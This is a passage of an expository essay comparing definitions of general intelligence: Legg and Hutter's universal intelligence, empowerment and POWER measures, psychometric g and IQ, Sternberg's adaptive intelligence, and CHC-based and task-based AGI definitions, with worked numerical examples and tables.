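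The factor 2^(−K(m)) is the weight of the environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. The weights have to be unequal because equal weights on infinitely many environments wouldn't have a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5, which a test would mark as wrong.

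Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in each environment because agents can trade early success for later success. They imagine one agent that soon earns 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. The first agent is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but behind by 900 to 936 after 1,000. If each environment has only a limited amount of reward, the environment determines how much reward an agent loses by being slow.

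A toy case shows how the sum works. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A expects rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 in them, and agent B expects 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Then

Υ(A) = 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.75

Υ(B) = 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.34.

A fourth environment, with weight 1/16, could give a reward of 0.2 whatever the agent does. It would raise both totals by 0.2 ÷ 16 = 0.0125, so A's lead would stay the same. Legg and Hutter discuss a more extreme case, a rich and complicated world that always gives the maximum reward. That world is hard to predict but easy to do well in, since an agent that does nothing does as well as any other. Environments like these can't change the ranking, but they give a score above zero even to an object that does nothing, such as a brick.

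The formula measures how well an agent chooses, averaged over many worlds, so an agent that chooses well may still do badly in one of them. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and, pointing to each in turn, asks "Yes or No?" A player gets the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No". By the thirteenth note a sensible player will have settled on "Yes", but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who gives that answer to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because the game with the gun needs a longer description than the game without it and so usually gets less weight. On average, the player who spots the pattern does better.

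Specialized systems score badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did superbly in one fairly complicated environment but could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever worked best.

### Measures of control itself

It helps to compare universal intelligence with formulas that really do measure control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, start from the observation that different creatures want things that have something in common. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. They wanted one quantity to cover all of these, and found it in the theory of communication. They treat the agent as if it were sending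 a message to itself through the world, with its actions at one end and its senses at the other:

empowerment = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S).

Here A is a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register afterward. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits the sensor reading provides about which actions the agent took. It depends on p(a), the probability that the agent picks each sequence, and empowerment is its largest value over all choices of p(a).

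If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. On a grid, an agent that can stay put or step to any of the four neighbouring squares, and can see where it ends up, has an empowerment of log2(5) = 2.32 bits. Over two steps, it has 25 possible action sequences but can end up on only 13 squares, so its empowerment is log2(13) = 3.70 bits.

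A totally paralysed person has an empowerment of 0 bits, because nothing she tries changes what she sees or feels. If she can give one reliable yes-or-no signal by blinking, and can tell that it got through, she has 1 bit. If her assistant misreads one blink in nine, she has about half a bit.

These figures are the same however clever she is. The formula gives the value for the best way of choosing actions, on the assumption that the agent is free to adopt it. It has no term for how she actually behaves, so any agent on the grid has 2.32 bits, whatever its intelligence.

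Klyubin and colleagues note, however, that an agent may gain empowerment by learning about its circumstances. Suppose two buttons turn a lamp on and off, but each morning someone tosses a coin to decide which does which. An agent that doesn't know the outcome has no control over the lamp, since either button is equally likely to light it. If it finds out, it has 1 bit of empowerment. Intelligence can therefore raise empowerment when it helps the agent discover how things work, but the formula measures only the resulting control.

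Empowerment also differs somewhat from what the control definition means by control. It doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so the ability to make a useless flash of light in a dark cave counts. It also excludes effects that the agent can't perceive. If you can make one of your neurons fire but never sense any effect, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could detect the firing. Similarly, if a novelist's last book starts a revolution after her death, that effect doesn't count towards her empowerment.

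Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, bring goals back in. Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, is how well an agent in a given situation could do on average over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average, over goals R, of [V*(s) − R(s)].

A goal R assigns a reward to every situation, and V*(s) is the total reward from the best possible course of action starting in situation s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight in that total by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

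Suppose an agent is in a hallway whose doors lead to sealed rooms, and it can never leave the room it enters. Each room's value to the agent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With n doors, the best room is worth n ÷ (n + 1) on average, so a hallway with one door has a POWER of 1/2, one with three doors has 3/4, and one with nine has 9/10. The agent with one door has no choice, so its POWER of 1/2 comes from luck alone, whereas its empowerment would be 0.

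The asterisk in V* stands for perfect play, so someone facing nine doors has a POWER of 9/10 even if he always walks into the worst room. POWER therefore describes a person's situation rather than their mind. An inheritance raises it and paralysis lowers it, as should happen with a measure of what a person is in a position to do.

### Whether a billion dollars belongs to the agent

Legg and Hutter's formula does not count inherited wealth as intelligence. A reader who defended the formula in the discussion under *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* argued that having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world. The reader thought the essay had confused power, the ability to achieve goals in one fixed environment, with the ability to earn rewards in a wide range of environments. The formula sums over environments where the agent is rich, poor, or surrounded by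 people who have never heard of money, and its way of reasoning is the only thing the agent brings to all of them.

The essay's author agreed that this might work for money but was less sure about strength and charisma, which we naturally think of as belonging to a person. The defender answered that the formula evaluates algorithms. One algorithm could be more charismatic than another if it came with social skills or could pick them up easily, but it makes no sense for one algorithm to be physically stronger than another, so strength has to be part of the environment.

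A definition that separates the mind from its body and resources gives the weightlifter and her sister the same score if they think equally well. It can also count an orator's skill as intelligence without counting a film star's good looks.

The same reasoning answers the objection from paralysis, although the exchange was about wealth. If muscles are part of the environment, paralysis changes a woman's environment but not the rule her brain uses to turn experience into commands. Υ adds up how well that rule would do in every environment, so her universal intelligence stays the same. The sum covers every healthy body she could have, so we don't need to choose one to imagine her in.

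The magic wand and the microbes also score low, because many environments reward something other than gold or growth. Legg and Hutter note that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Block's table of answers is the exception, and Legg and Hutter accept that it would count as intelligent. If an agent does well across a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. A large enough finite table can come as close as we like to any agent's score, because the total reward in each environment is finite and rewards that come very late add almost nothing to it. Someone who agrees with Block that the table is not intelligent will not accept Υ as a definition of intelligence, even though it handles bodies and bank accounts correctly.

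The essay ultimately concedes that the definition works given its background assumptions. But Legg and Hutter's collection quotes the definition without those assumptions. Several other entries, such as Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems", have no mathematics to supply such assumptions, so the heiress is still a counterexample to them.

### Brains are physical too

The defence assumes a boundary between the algorithm and the world, but a brain is as much part of the body as a muscle is. When the essay's author raised this, the defender conceded that the boundary "gets fuzzier" when the agent is embedded, meaning that the agent is part of the world it acts on.

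Nothing in Legg and Hutter's framework can damage, tire or intoxicate an agent. An environment can send the agent misleading observations, but it can't change the rule π. It also stays the same until the agent acts, however long that takes. If one woman takes a minute to choose each action and another takes a century, and they choose the same ones, they have the same universal intelligence, even though the second woman would die before her second action in any real environment. Legg and Hutter point out that their measure does reward learning from few observations.

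It is also unclear whether rewards belong to the agent or the environment. Legg and Hutter put them in the environment, but they concede that humans judge internally what is good or bad, as when touching something hot causes pain, so perhaps this judgement should be part of the agent. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum for ever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would add a third component, a separate goal system that monitors the environment and rewards the agent.

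*Open Ended Intelligence* objects more fundamentally that real agents have to form their own boundaries and goals, and that doing so may itself take intelligence. On this view, general intelligence starts with working out what the problem is, whereas Legg and Hutter's agent is given its problem. Finding a good scientific question would raise an agent's score under their formula only if some environment happens to reward it.

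A defender can answer that the boundary between an agent and its circumstances may be useful even if it is not a fact of nature. The boundary is often easy to draw for software, because engineers can run the same program in a warehouse robot and in a chat window, so it is natural to treat the program as the agent and the robot as its circumstances. It is less clear for the paralysed physicist than for the machines Legg and Hutter had in mind, because nobody has moved a person's brain to another body, and the brain's abilities depend on sleep, blood sugar and years of practice with a particular pair of hands.

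People who prefer to repair the definition in words, by limiting it to "cognitive" tasks, face the same difficulty. The definition is circular if a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence, and it includes catching a ball if a cognitive task is anything the brain does. In the exchange with Linch, Ngo agreed that it would be better to define intelligence by the processes involved, such as planning and abstraction. But he thought defining it by behaviour had been a good way to start, when many people were reluctant to discuss very intelligent machines.

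Linch had a further reason to want such a definition. If intelligence *is* success across environments, then by definition greater intelligence can't make an agent less successful overall, when whether it can should be an empirical question. Linch's example was an agent that others trust more because it can prove that it isn't very clever. If this helped the agent often enough, it would be the more intelligent one under Legg and Hutter's definition, which Linch found odd. With a definition based on planning and abstraction, we could simply say that the less intelligent agent does better.

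### The choice of computer

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can work out K for every environment. Finding a description of an environment shows that K is at most the length of that description, but there is no general way to show that a shorter one doesn't exist.

Legg and Hutter answer that they are offering a definition and not a test, and they compare it with the definition of randomness. A mathematician can define a random sequence as one without any pattern that a program could exploit, although nobody can check a sequence for every pattern. If we defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They argue that it is better to keep the strong definition and look for better tests. In practice, a researcher could sample programs that describe environments, try the agent in each, and replace K with a measure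 that is computable because it also accounts for how long a program runs. This is a good answer to the complaint about K, although intelligence is then no longer easy to observe.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. The shortest description of an environment depends on the language used to write it, just as a cake recipe is shorter in a language that has a word for "sponge". This hardly matters for K itself. A program for one machine will run on another if a fixed translator is added at the front, so the two values of K never differ by more than the length of the translator. But the weights in Υ are powers of two, so a difference of 10 bits in K changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, and a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10^30.

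Suppose we add a fifth environment to the toy case, one that gives a reward of 1 to agents that behave like B and 0 to agents that behave like A. If its weight is 1/32, A still scores higher than B, 0.76 to 0.39. On a machine where the fifth environment has the shortest description, its weight is 1/2, and the weights of the other four drop to 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. A's total is then 0.38 and B's is 0.68, although neither agent has changed.

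Legg and Hutter had already admitted that changing the reference machine could change the ranking. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that presses the same button for ever, there is a reference machine on which its universal intelligence is as close as you like to the maximum. As in the toy case, the method is to choose a language in which the worlds that suit the agent have very short descriptions.

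A ranking of two agents would hold under any choice of weights if one did at least as well as the other in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that there are no such pairs, because if two agents ever behave differently, some computable environment rewards what the first one did and punishes what the second one did.

The usual reply is that these machines are contrived and that we should use a simple, natural one. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, and they found that natural choices made little difference to the ranking of the very simple agents they discussed. That is plausible, but they also reported that attempts to single out the simplest machine had not produced an elegant solution. Υ was meant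 to replace judgements about which worlds are simple, but it will depend on such a judgement until someone finds that solution.

Even with an agreed machine, we could infer little from a high score about how much an agent could achieve in our world. Suppose that 100 bits were enough to describe the Earth and an agent's place on it, which is surely far too few. Everything the agent did here could then add at most 2^(−100) to its universal intelligence, or less than one part in 10^30. Two agents could have practically the same score even if one succeeded at everything on Earth and the other at nothing. An agent that learns quickly in thousands of simple worlds would probably learn quickly in a complicated one too, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, so the evidence has to come from testing agents.

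## Intelligence as what mental tests measure

Psychologists have been testing people since the start of the twentieth century, and many of them take intelligence to be whatever ability, or set of abilities, best explains the results. This psychometric account goes further than Boring's remark that intelligence is what the tests test. It treats a score as evidence of an ability, but the score can be misleading, as when someone gets a high score by stealing the answer key.

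The main support for this account is a pattern that the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. Children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in mental tests of almost every kind. For example, people who know a lot of words also tend to be good at completing patterns of shapes, although knowing the words doesn't help them with the shapes. One might have expected the opposite, since time spent on words leaves less time for everything else.

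### From a table of correlations to g

A correlation of 1 between two tests means that scores on one rise in perfect step with scores on the other, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no such relationship. Here are some invented but fairly typical correlations among four tests:

| | Vocabulary | Matrices | Digit Span | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
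| Matrices | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Digit Span | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Coding | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

In Vocabulary, test-takers explain what words mean. In Matrices, they see a grid of patterns with one missing and choose the piece that completes it. In Digit Span, they repeat lists of digits from memory, and in Coding, they have limited time to copy the symbols that go with a row of digits.

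Factor analysis is a method for explaining a table like this with a small number of unseen variables, called factors. Suppose the four tests share one factor, g, and nothing else. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with g, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for Vocabulary, 0.7 for Matrices, 0.6 for Digit Span and 0.5 for Coding reproduce the whole table. For example, the correlation between Vocabulary and Matrices is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

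Finding these numbers doesn't require measuring g directly. The square of Vocabulary's loading is its correlation with Matrices times its correlation with Digit Span, divided by the correlation between those two: 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, which is 0.8 squared. The method can also fail, because one factor is enough only if 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 are all equal. Here they all equal 0.168, but real tables never fit so neatly.

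Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in people's scores that g accounts for. In the example, this is 64% for Vocabulary and 25% for Coding, and it averages about 44%. With real tests, g typically accounts for 40% to 50%, so at least half of the differences come from something else, such as a more specific skill, practice or a bad night's sleep.

The g factor summarises the correlations between test scores but doesn't show what causes them. Spearman suspected that the cause was a kind of mental energy. His critic Godfrey Thomson thought that the same pattern could arise without any single cause. If the mind had 100 unrelated processes and each test drew on 50 of them at random, two tests would share about 25, which is enough to give them a correlation of about 0.5. Factor analysis also depends on people differing in ability. If everyone had the same abilities, the correlations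 and g would disappear, though people could still reason.

IQ began as a real quotient. An eight-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had a mental age of 10, and therefore an IQ of 10 ÷ 8 × 100 = 125. That doesn't work for adults, because a typical forty-year-old doesn't do twice as well as a typical twenty-year-old. Wechsler replaced mental age with a comparison between the person and her peer group, as the encyclopedia entry *Wechsler, David* explains. Publishers now try out a test on a large sample of people and convert the scores so that

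IQ = 100 + 15 × z,

where z is how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) the person is above the average for her age. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. An IQ is therefore a position among other people and not an amount of anything. Someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

Two tests of memory usually correlate more strongly than g alone would predict, and so do two tests of verbal knowledge. Psychologists account for this by adding layers of narrower abilities below g. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which many test designers now follow, combines the work of Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes it as having g at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The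 broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory and processing speed, but also smell, touch and psychomotor abilities (skill in moving the body). The model therefore covers more than thinking, although ordinary IQ tests don't test smell.

### What paralysis does to a score

A test-taker answers a Matrices puzzle by choosing one of several pieces. She gets the same mark whether she points to the right piece, says its number or blinks when somebody else points to it, and the mark doesn't depend on what her answer accomplishes. The woman who became paralysed overnight therefore keeps her score on questions like this, provided she can still signal a choice, and the heiress gains no IQ points from her billion dollars. The psychometric account matches the ordinary verdict on both women, and nobody has to decide whether a body is part of the agent or part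 of its environment.

Some subtests do need a working hand. In Coding the test-taker writes the symbols with a pencil, and in Block Design she arranges coloured blocks to match a picture. *Cognitive Profiles of Children with Low Motor Performance* (2022) points out that Coding requires hand-eye coordination as well as mental speed, memory and attention. It also describes earlier studies in which children with developmental coordination disorder, which makes them clumsy, had lower IQs than other children of the same age and sex. But they did best on Picture Concepts, a subtest that mostly requires abstract thinking.

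The four tests in the table show how much this could matter. Suppose a woman scores two standard deviations above average on every one. Adding up her scores and converting the total to an IQ gives 140. She then loses the use of her hands, and her Coding score drops to three standard deviations below average. The same calculation now gives 115. She has lost 25 points even though she reasons as well as before, so the paraplegic-genius objection applies to this test too.

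Leaving out Coding solves most of the problem. Her IQ on the other three tests is 137, and their total measures g almost as well as the total of all four, with a correlation of 0.86 instead of 0.87, because Coding had the lowest loading. Wechsler's scale for children has a motor-free version that works this way. According to *Wechsler Scale Intelligence Testing in Males with Dystrophinopathies* (2022), it calculates IQ from six subtests that don't involve movement, including Vocabulary, Visual Puzzles and Digit Span, and psychologists have used it successfully with adolescents who have cerebral palsy.

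Testers can also keep the questions and change how people answer them. In eye-pointing, the test-taker looks at the answer she chooses. In partner-assisted scanning, a helper goes through the options until she signals her choice. Stadskleiv, Latham and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Cognition and Language Using Alternative Response Modalities*, had 39 pairs of students try these methods and counted their departures from the correct procedure. Some pairs made none and one made about 80, though neither method was more error-prone than the other. A low score may therefore result from the examiner's mistakes. Many disabled people never get a score. Fewer than a third of children with cerebral palsy take part in standardized assessments, according to Karlsson, Honan and colleagues (2022), in *A validation and acceptability study of cognitive testing*.

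None of this helps someone who can't move even her eyes, because every standard test requires some movement, as *The use of P300-based BCIs in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2012) notes. The alternative is to read answers from the brain. *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2008) describes a patient with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The patient learned, using a brain-computer interface, which symbols went together and then grouped them as healthy people do. That was only one patient, and *Screening for Cognitive Function in Complete Immobility Using Brain–Machine Interfaces* (2018) reports that about half of people with ALS have some cognitive deficit, usually a mild one. On the psychometric account, the intelligence of a person nobody can test is unknown, even though her empowerment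 is known to be zero.

### Wechsler's definition and Wechsler's tests

Wechsler's definition of intelligence includes dealing effectively with the environment, which is close to the control definition. But examiners using his scales ask people to define words, complete patterns and repeat digits backwards, and don't observe how they manage their jobs or bills.

Wechsler knew that intelligence, as he defined it, involved more than reasoning. According to *David Wechsler, PhD*, a page from Pearson, which publishes his tests, he saw intelligence as an effect rather than a cause and thought that personality contributed to it. But his definition is hard to reconcile with the motor-free test. If dealing effectively with the environment is part of intelligence, a woman who can't move has lost some of hers, and the motor-free test overestimates what is left. If that test is more accurate, as its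 designers believe, then intelligence helps people deal effectively with the environment, but doing so isn't part of intelligence. The American Psychological Association's 1995 definition, quoted in *Intelligence as a Developing Function* (2017), has the same problem because it lists adapting effectively to the environment alongside reasoning and learning.

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted a definition that fits the tests better. The *Wall Street Journal* published her statement, signed by 52 researchers, in response to the furore over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and American society. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. The closest it comes to control is "'figuring out' what to do", which means choosing an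 action, not carrying it out. Gottfredson lists physical capabilities among the traits that matter for many jobs but are useful in a narrower range of situations than intelligence. She also writes that a high IQ doesn't guarantee success in life, which would make little sense if intelligence were a kind of success.

The 52 signatures show considerable support but not a consensus. Gottfredson invited 131 researchers, and 48 of the 100 who replied in time declined to sign. Only four of them said they declined mainly because they disagreed with her concept of intelligence, though ten gave no reason. The most contentious parts of the statement, on differences in average IQ between racial groups, have no bearing on what the word "intelligence" means.

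### Sternberg's objection

In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, Robert Sternberg (2019) says he thinks psychologists have lost sight of their own definitions of intelligence. Nearly all of these involve adapting to the environment, he points out, but the tests measure things like vocabulary, memory and speed. He proposes a concept of adaptive intelligence, which, like his 1985 definition, covers shaping and choosing environments as well as adapting to them. He doesn't count cockroaches among the more intelligent species because, although they have been well adapted for about 300 million years, they have little ability to shape their environment or choose another.

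Sternberg is particularly critical of how test designers show that their tests measure intelligence. They often compare a new test with older ones, but agreement shows only that the tests measure the same thing, which may not be intelligence. They also check that scores rise during childhood and go with good grades and successful careers. Height also rises during childhood and tends to go with success, but it isn't intelligence. Grades and careers also matter more in some cultures than in others. Sternberg and his colleagues studied Yup'ik children in Alaska who could drive a dog sled for many miles across frozen tundra with no obvious landmarks, a journey he thinks would have killed most of their teachers.

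Sternberg also points out that IQs rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, yet clever people endangered the species by inventing nuclear weapons and helping overheat the planet. He asks why the ability to continue a number series should be a better sign of intelligence than the ability to think of ways to prevent a disaster.

The argument from culture is a good objection to particular tests. A test designed for children in Chicago may be a poor guide to how well a Yup'ik child reasons. But one could respond by writing a better test. Sternberg himself believes the basic processes of intelligence, such as recognizing a problem, choosing a strategy and checking whether it worked, are the same everywhere.

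The argument from the fate of the species is weaker. A factory owner who poisons a river may understand what he is doing and not care, or he may expect his competitors to do so anyway. Sternberg considers the reply that greed is to blame, not a lack of intelligence, and answers that adaptive intelligence by definition requires behaviour that helps the species or its genes to survive. That stipulation is clear, but it gives people who use "intelligence" differently no reason to change their usage. If we judge adaptation by its results, the paralysed woman is also a problem for Sternberg, because she can do much less to shape her surroundings and may be unable to leave them. The concept can also extend well beyond people. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* (2026) draws on his work in discussing intelligence in plants.

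Researchers who defend g can accept much of what Sternberg writes about culture. *Neuroenergetics and “General Intelligence”* (2020) agrees that different places call for different skills, but holds that people probably need similar resources everywhere to acquire them, including a good supply of energy to the brain and knowledgeable teachers. It treats g as an acceptable estimate of how well adapted people are in cultures that rely on words and numbers. Gottfredson's statement suggests another reply, that driving a dog sled is a valuable skill but doesn't help with a tax return, whereas reasoning helps with both. Test scores also predict performance at school and work to some extent, though Sternberg thinks this mainly shows what one culture rewards.

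In *An Empirical Test of the Concept of the Adaptively Intelligent Attitude*, Sternberg, Soleimani Dashtaki and Baydil (2024) argue that intelligence includes both abilities and an attitude, which is how people choose to use those abilities. They don't think anyone can measure the two entirely separately, because someone who considers a test pointless may not try very hard. This is a fair reason to be cautious about low scores, but it is compatible with the view that the person who didn't try is more intelligent than her score suggests.

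Sternberg's theories have also inspired tests of scientific reasoning. *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* (2025) describes tasks in which people think of alternative hypotheses, design experiments and decide whether a journal should publish a paper. These tasks are much closer to a scientist's work than continuing a series of numbers is. But examiners mark the answers against a list of criteria, and the people tested don't have to run the experiments they design. A paralysed scientist could do all the tasks, so they measure judgement more than the ability to manipulate the environment.

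### Giving the tests to machines

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, apply the CHC model to AI. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and adapt tasks from human tests to assess them. They scored two of OpenAI's models:

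| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

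These scores are now old. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two models in August 2026, although AI companies had released much stronger ones. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When the essay later went out in a newsletter, he added that the latest models had made him more confident in these figures.

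Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". A paralysed adult could therefore score close to 100%, losing at most a little on tasks such as moving a mouse pointer quickly. But visual processing is worth 10%, so blindness lowers a person's score more than paralysis does under this definition, and the reason for the difference isn't obvious.

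AI models have had a problem similar to the one Coding causes for people with paralysed hands. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known test of the Matrices type, when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models mainly had trouble seeing the puzzles, not reasoning about them. That is plausible, but whoever describes a puzzle in words has already picked out the shapes that matter, and a person looking at the picture has to do that as part of solving it.

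The same CHC model can also support a scale in which the body counts for a lot. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives half the marks for reasoning with numbers, pictures, words and unfamiliar problems, and half for sensory and motor ability. A program that reasoned perfectly but had no senses or limbs would score 0.5 out of 1. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same division and justifies it by the body's importance in human thinking. CHC can't settle which scale is better. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the theory predates the dispute about AGI, but that researchers who apply it to AI still have to choose how to adapt the tests and how to weight them.

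Adding up the ten scores is one of those choices. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a sum lets great strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. Multiplying the scores would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it had no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a model with a total of 90% and no such memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Ordinary IQ tests penalize such a deficit less. Henry Molaison, an American who could hardly form any new memories after brain surgery in 1953, still had an above-average IQ.

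A more basic doubt is whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. If the monitor showed 0, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. They describe the score on a test question as

X = α + λξ + ε,

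where ξ is the ability that the question is supposed to measure, λ is the question's loading on that ability, α is a constant that reflects how easy the question is, and ε is everything else that affects the score. Comparing two groups fairly requires measurement invariance, which means that members with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to.

Digit Span shows how this can fail. People who can repeat long lists of digits also tend to reason well, which is why the test had a loading of 0.6 in the earlier table. A voice recorder can repeat a thousand digits, but this is no evidence that it can reason. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which Sühr and colleagues also cite, found that models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality poorly predicted how they behaved in related tasks. Those tests measure attitudes,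 so the finding is only indirect evidence about tests of reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by not inferring general intelligence from one or two tests. A voice recorder would score almost nothing on their scale. They also recommend rephrasing the questions, in case a company has trained its model on the answers. The two groups are not entirely opposed, and Olawale Salaudeen belongs to both. In September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra prompted talk of an "AGI era", a researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* still saw no definition or measure stable enough to support the claim.

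Psychologists can infer from a few tests how a person will probably do on others, because a century of research has found that the scores correlate. Those correlations come from people, so researchers have to test many models to look for a similar pattern in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues mention studies in which many abilities of AI systems improved together as the computing power used to train them increased. Researchers could extract a general factor from results like these, but it might mostly reflect how much computing power each developer could afford.

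## General intelligence as success across tasks

The task-based account treats general intelligence as success across a wide range of tasks, usually ones humans can do. It makes no claim about g or any other underlying factor, just as an employer can test whether an applicant types, drives and speaks Spanish without a theory of what those skills have in common. Someone who succeeded at nearly all the tasks would be generally intelligent even if success at the different tasks had no common cause.

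This definition also differs from the control definition, because success at a set task doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. A program that answers exam questions on a sealed computer does as well as one whose answers governments act on. The heiress's billion dollars won't help her once the exam has started, and the paralysed physicist can pass it if someone records his answers.

But without an underlying factor, there is less reason to infer from a few tests how a system would do on all the others. Supporters of the account therefore have to say which tasks count, how well a system must do them, and whom it should be compared with.

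### Cognitive tasks and paid work

Chen and his co-authors, who say current language models have general intelligence, define it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson, they require both breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. A pocket calculator, for example, is very good at arithmetic but has no ability in other domains.

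They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first includes adequate conversation, the second includes solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they think is more than we ask of individual people. Early in 2026 they judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentioned in passing that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

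OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a more commercial standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Chen and his co-authors disagree that intelligence requires autonomy, comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. They also regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not as part of what it is.

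The Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) finds some merit in the charter's definition, because economic value could serve as a measure. But it points out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. It also objects that a system produces no economic value until it is used, and the law might forbid using a system that could do the work. Another problem is that what counts as valuable work changes with prices. If machines translate documents for almost nothing, translation stops being economically valuable, although it is as hard for a person as it ever was.

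Another proposal they discuss comes closer to the control definition. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman suggested testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Since every system would start with the same sum, none would have the heiress's advantage. But a system that bet everything on one share and got lucky would pass, and a brilliant mathematician with no interest in business would probably fail.

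### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Morris and her co-authors prefer a grid. One side shows performance, or how well a system does compared with people. The other shows generality, which is either narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). These are some of the systems they placed on it in 2023:

| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
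|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
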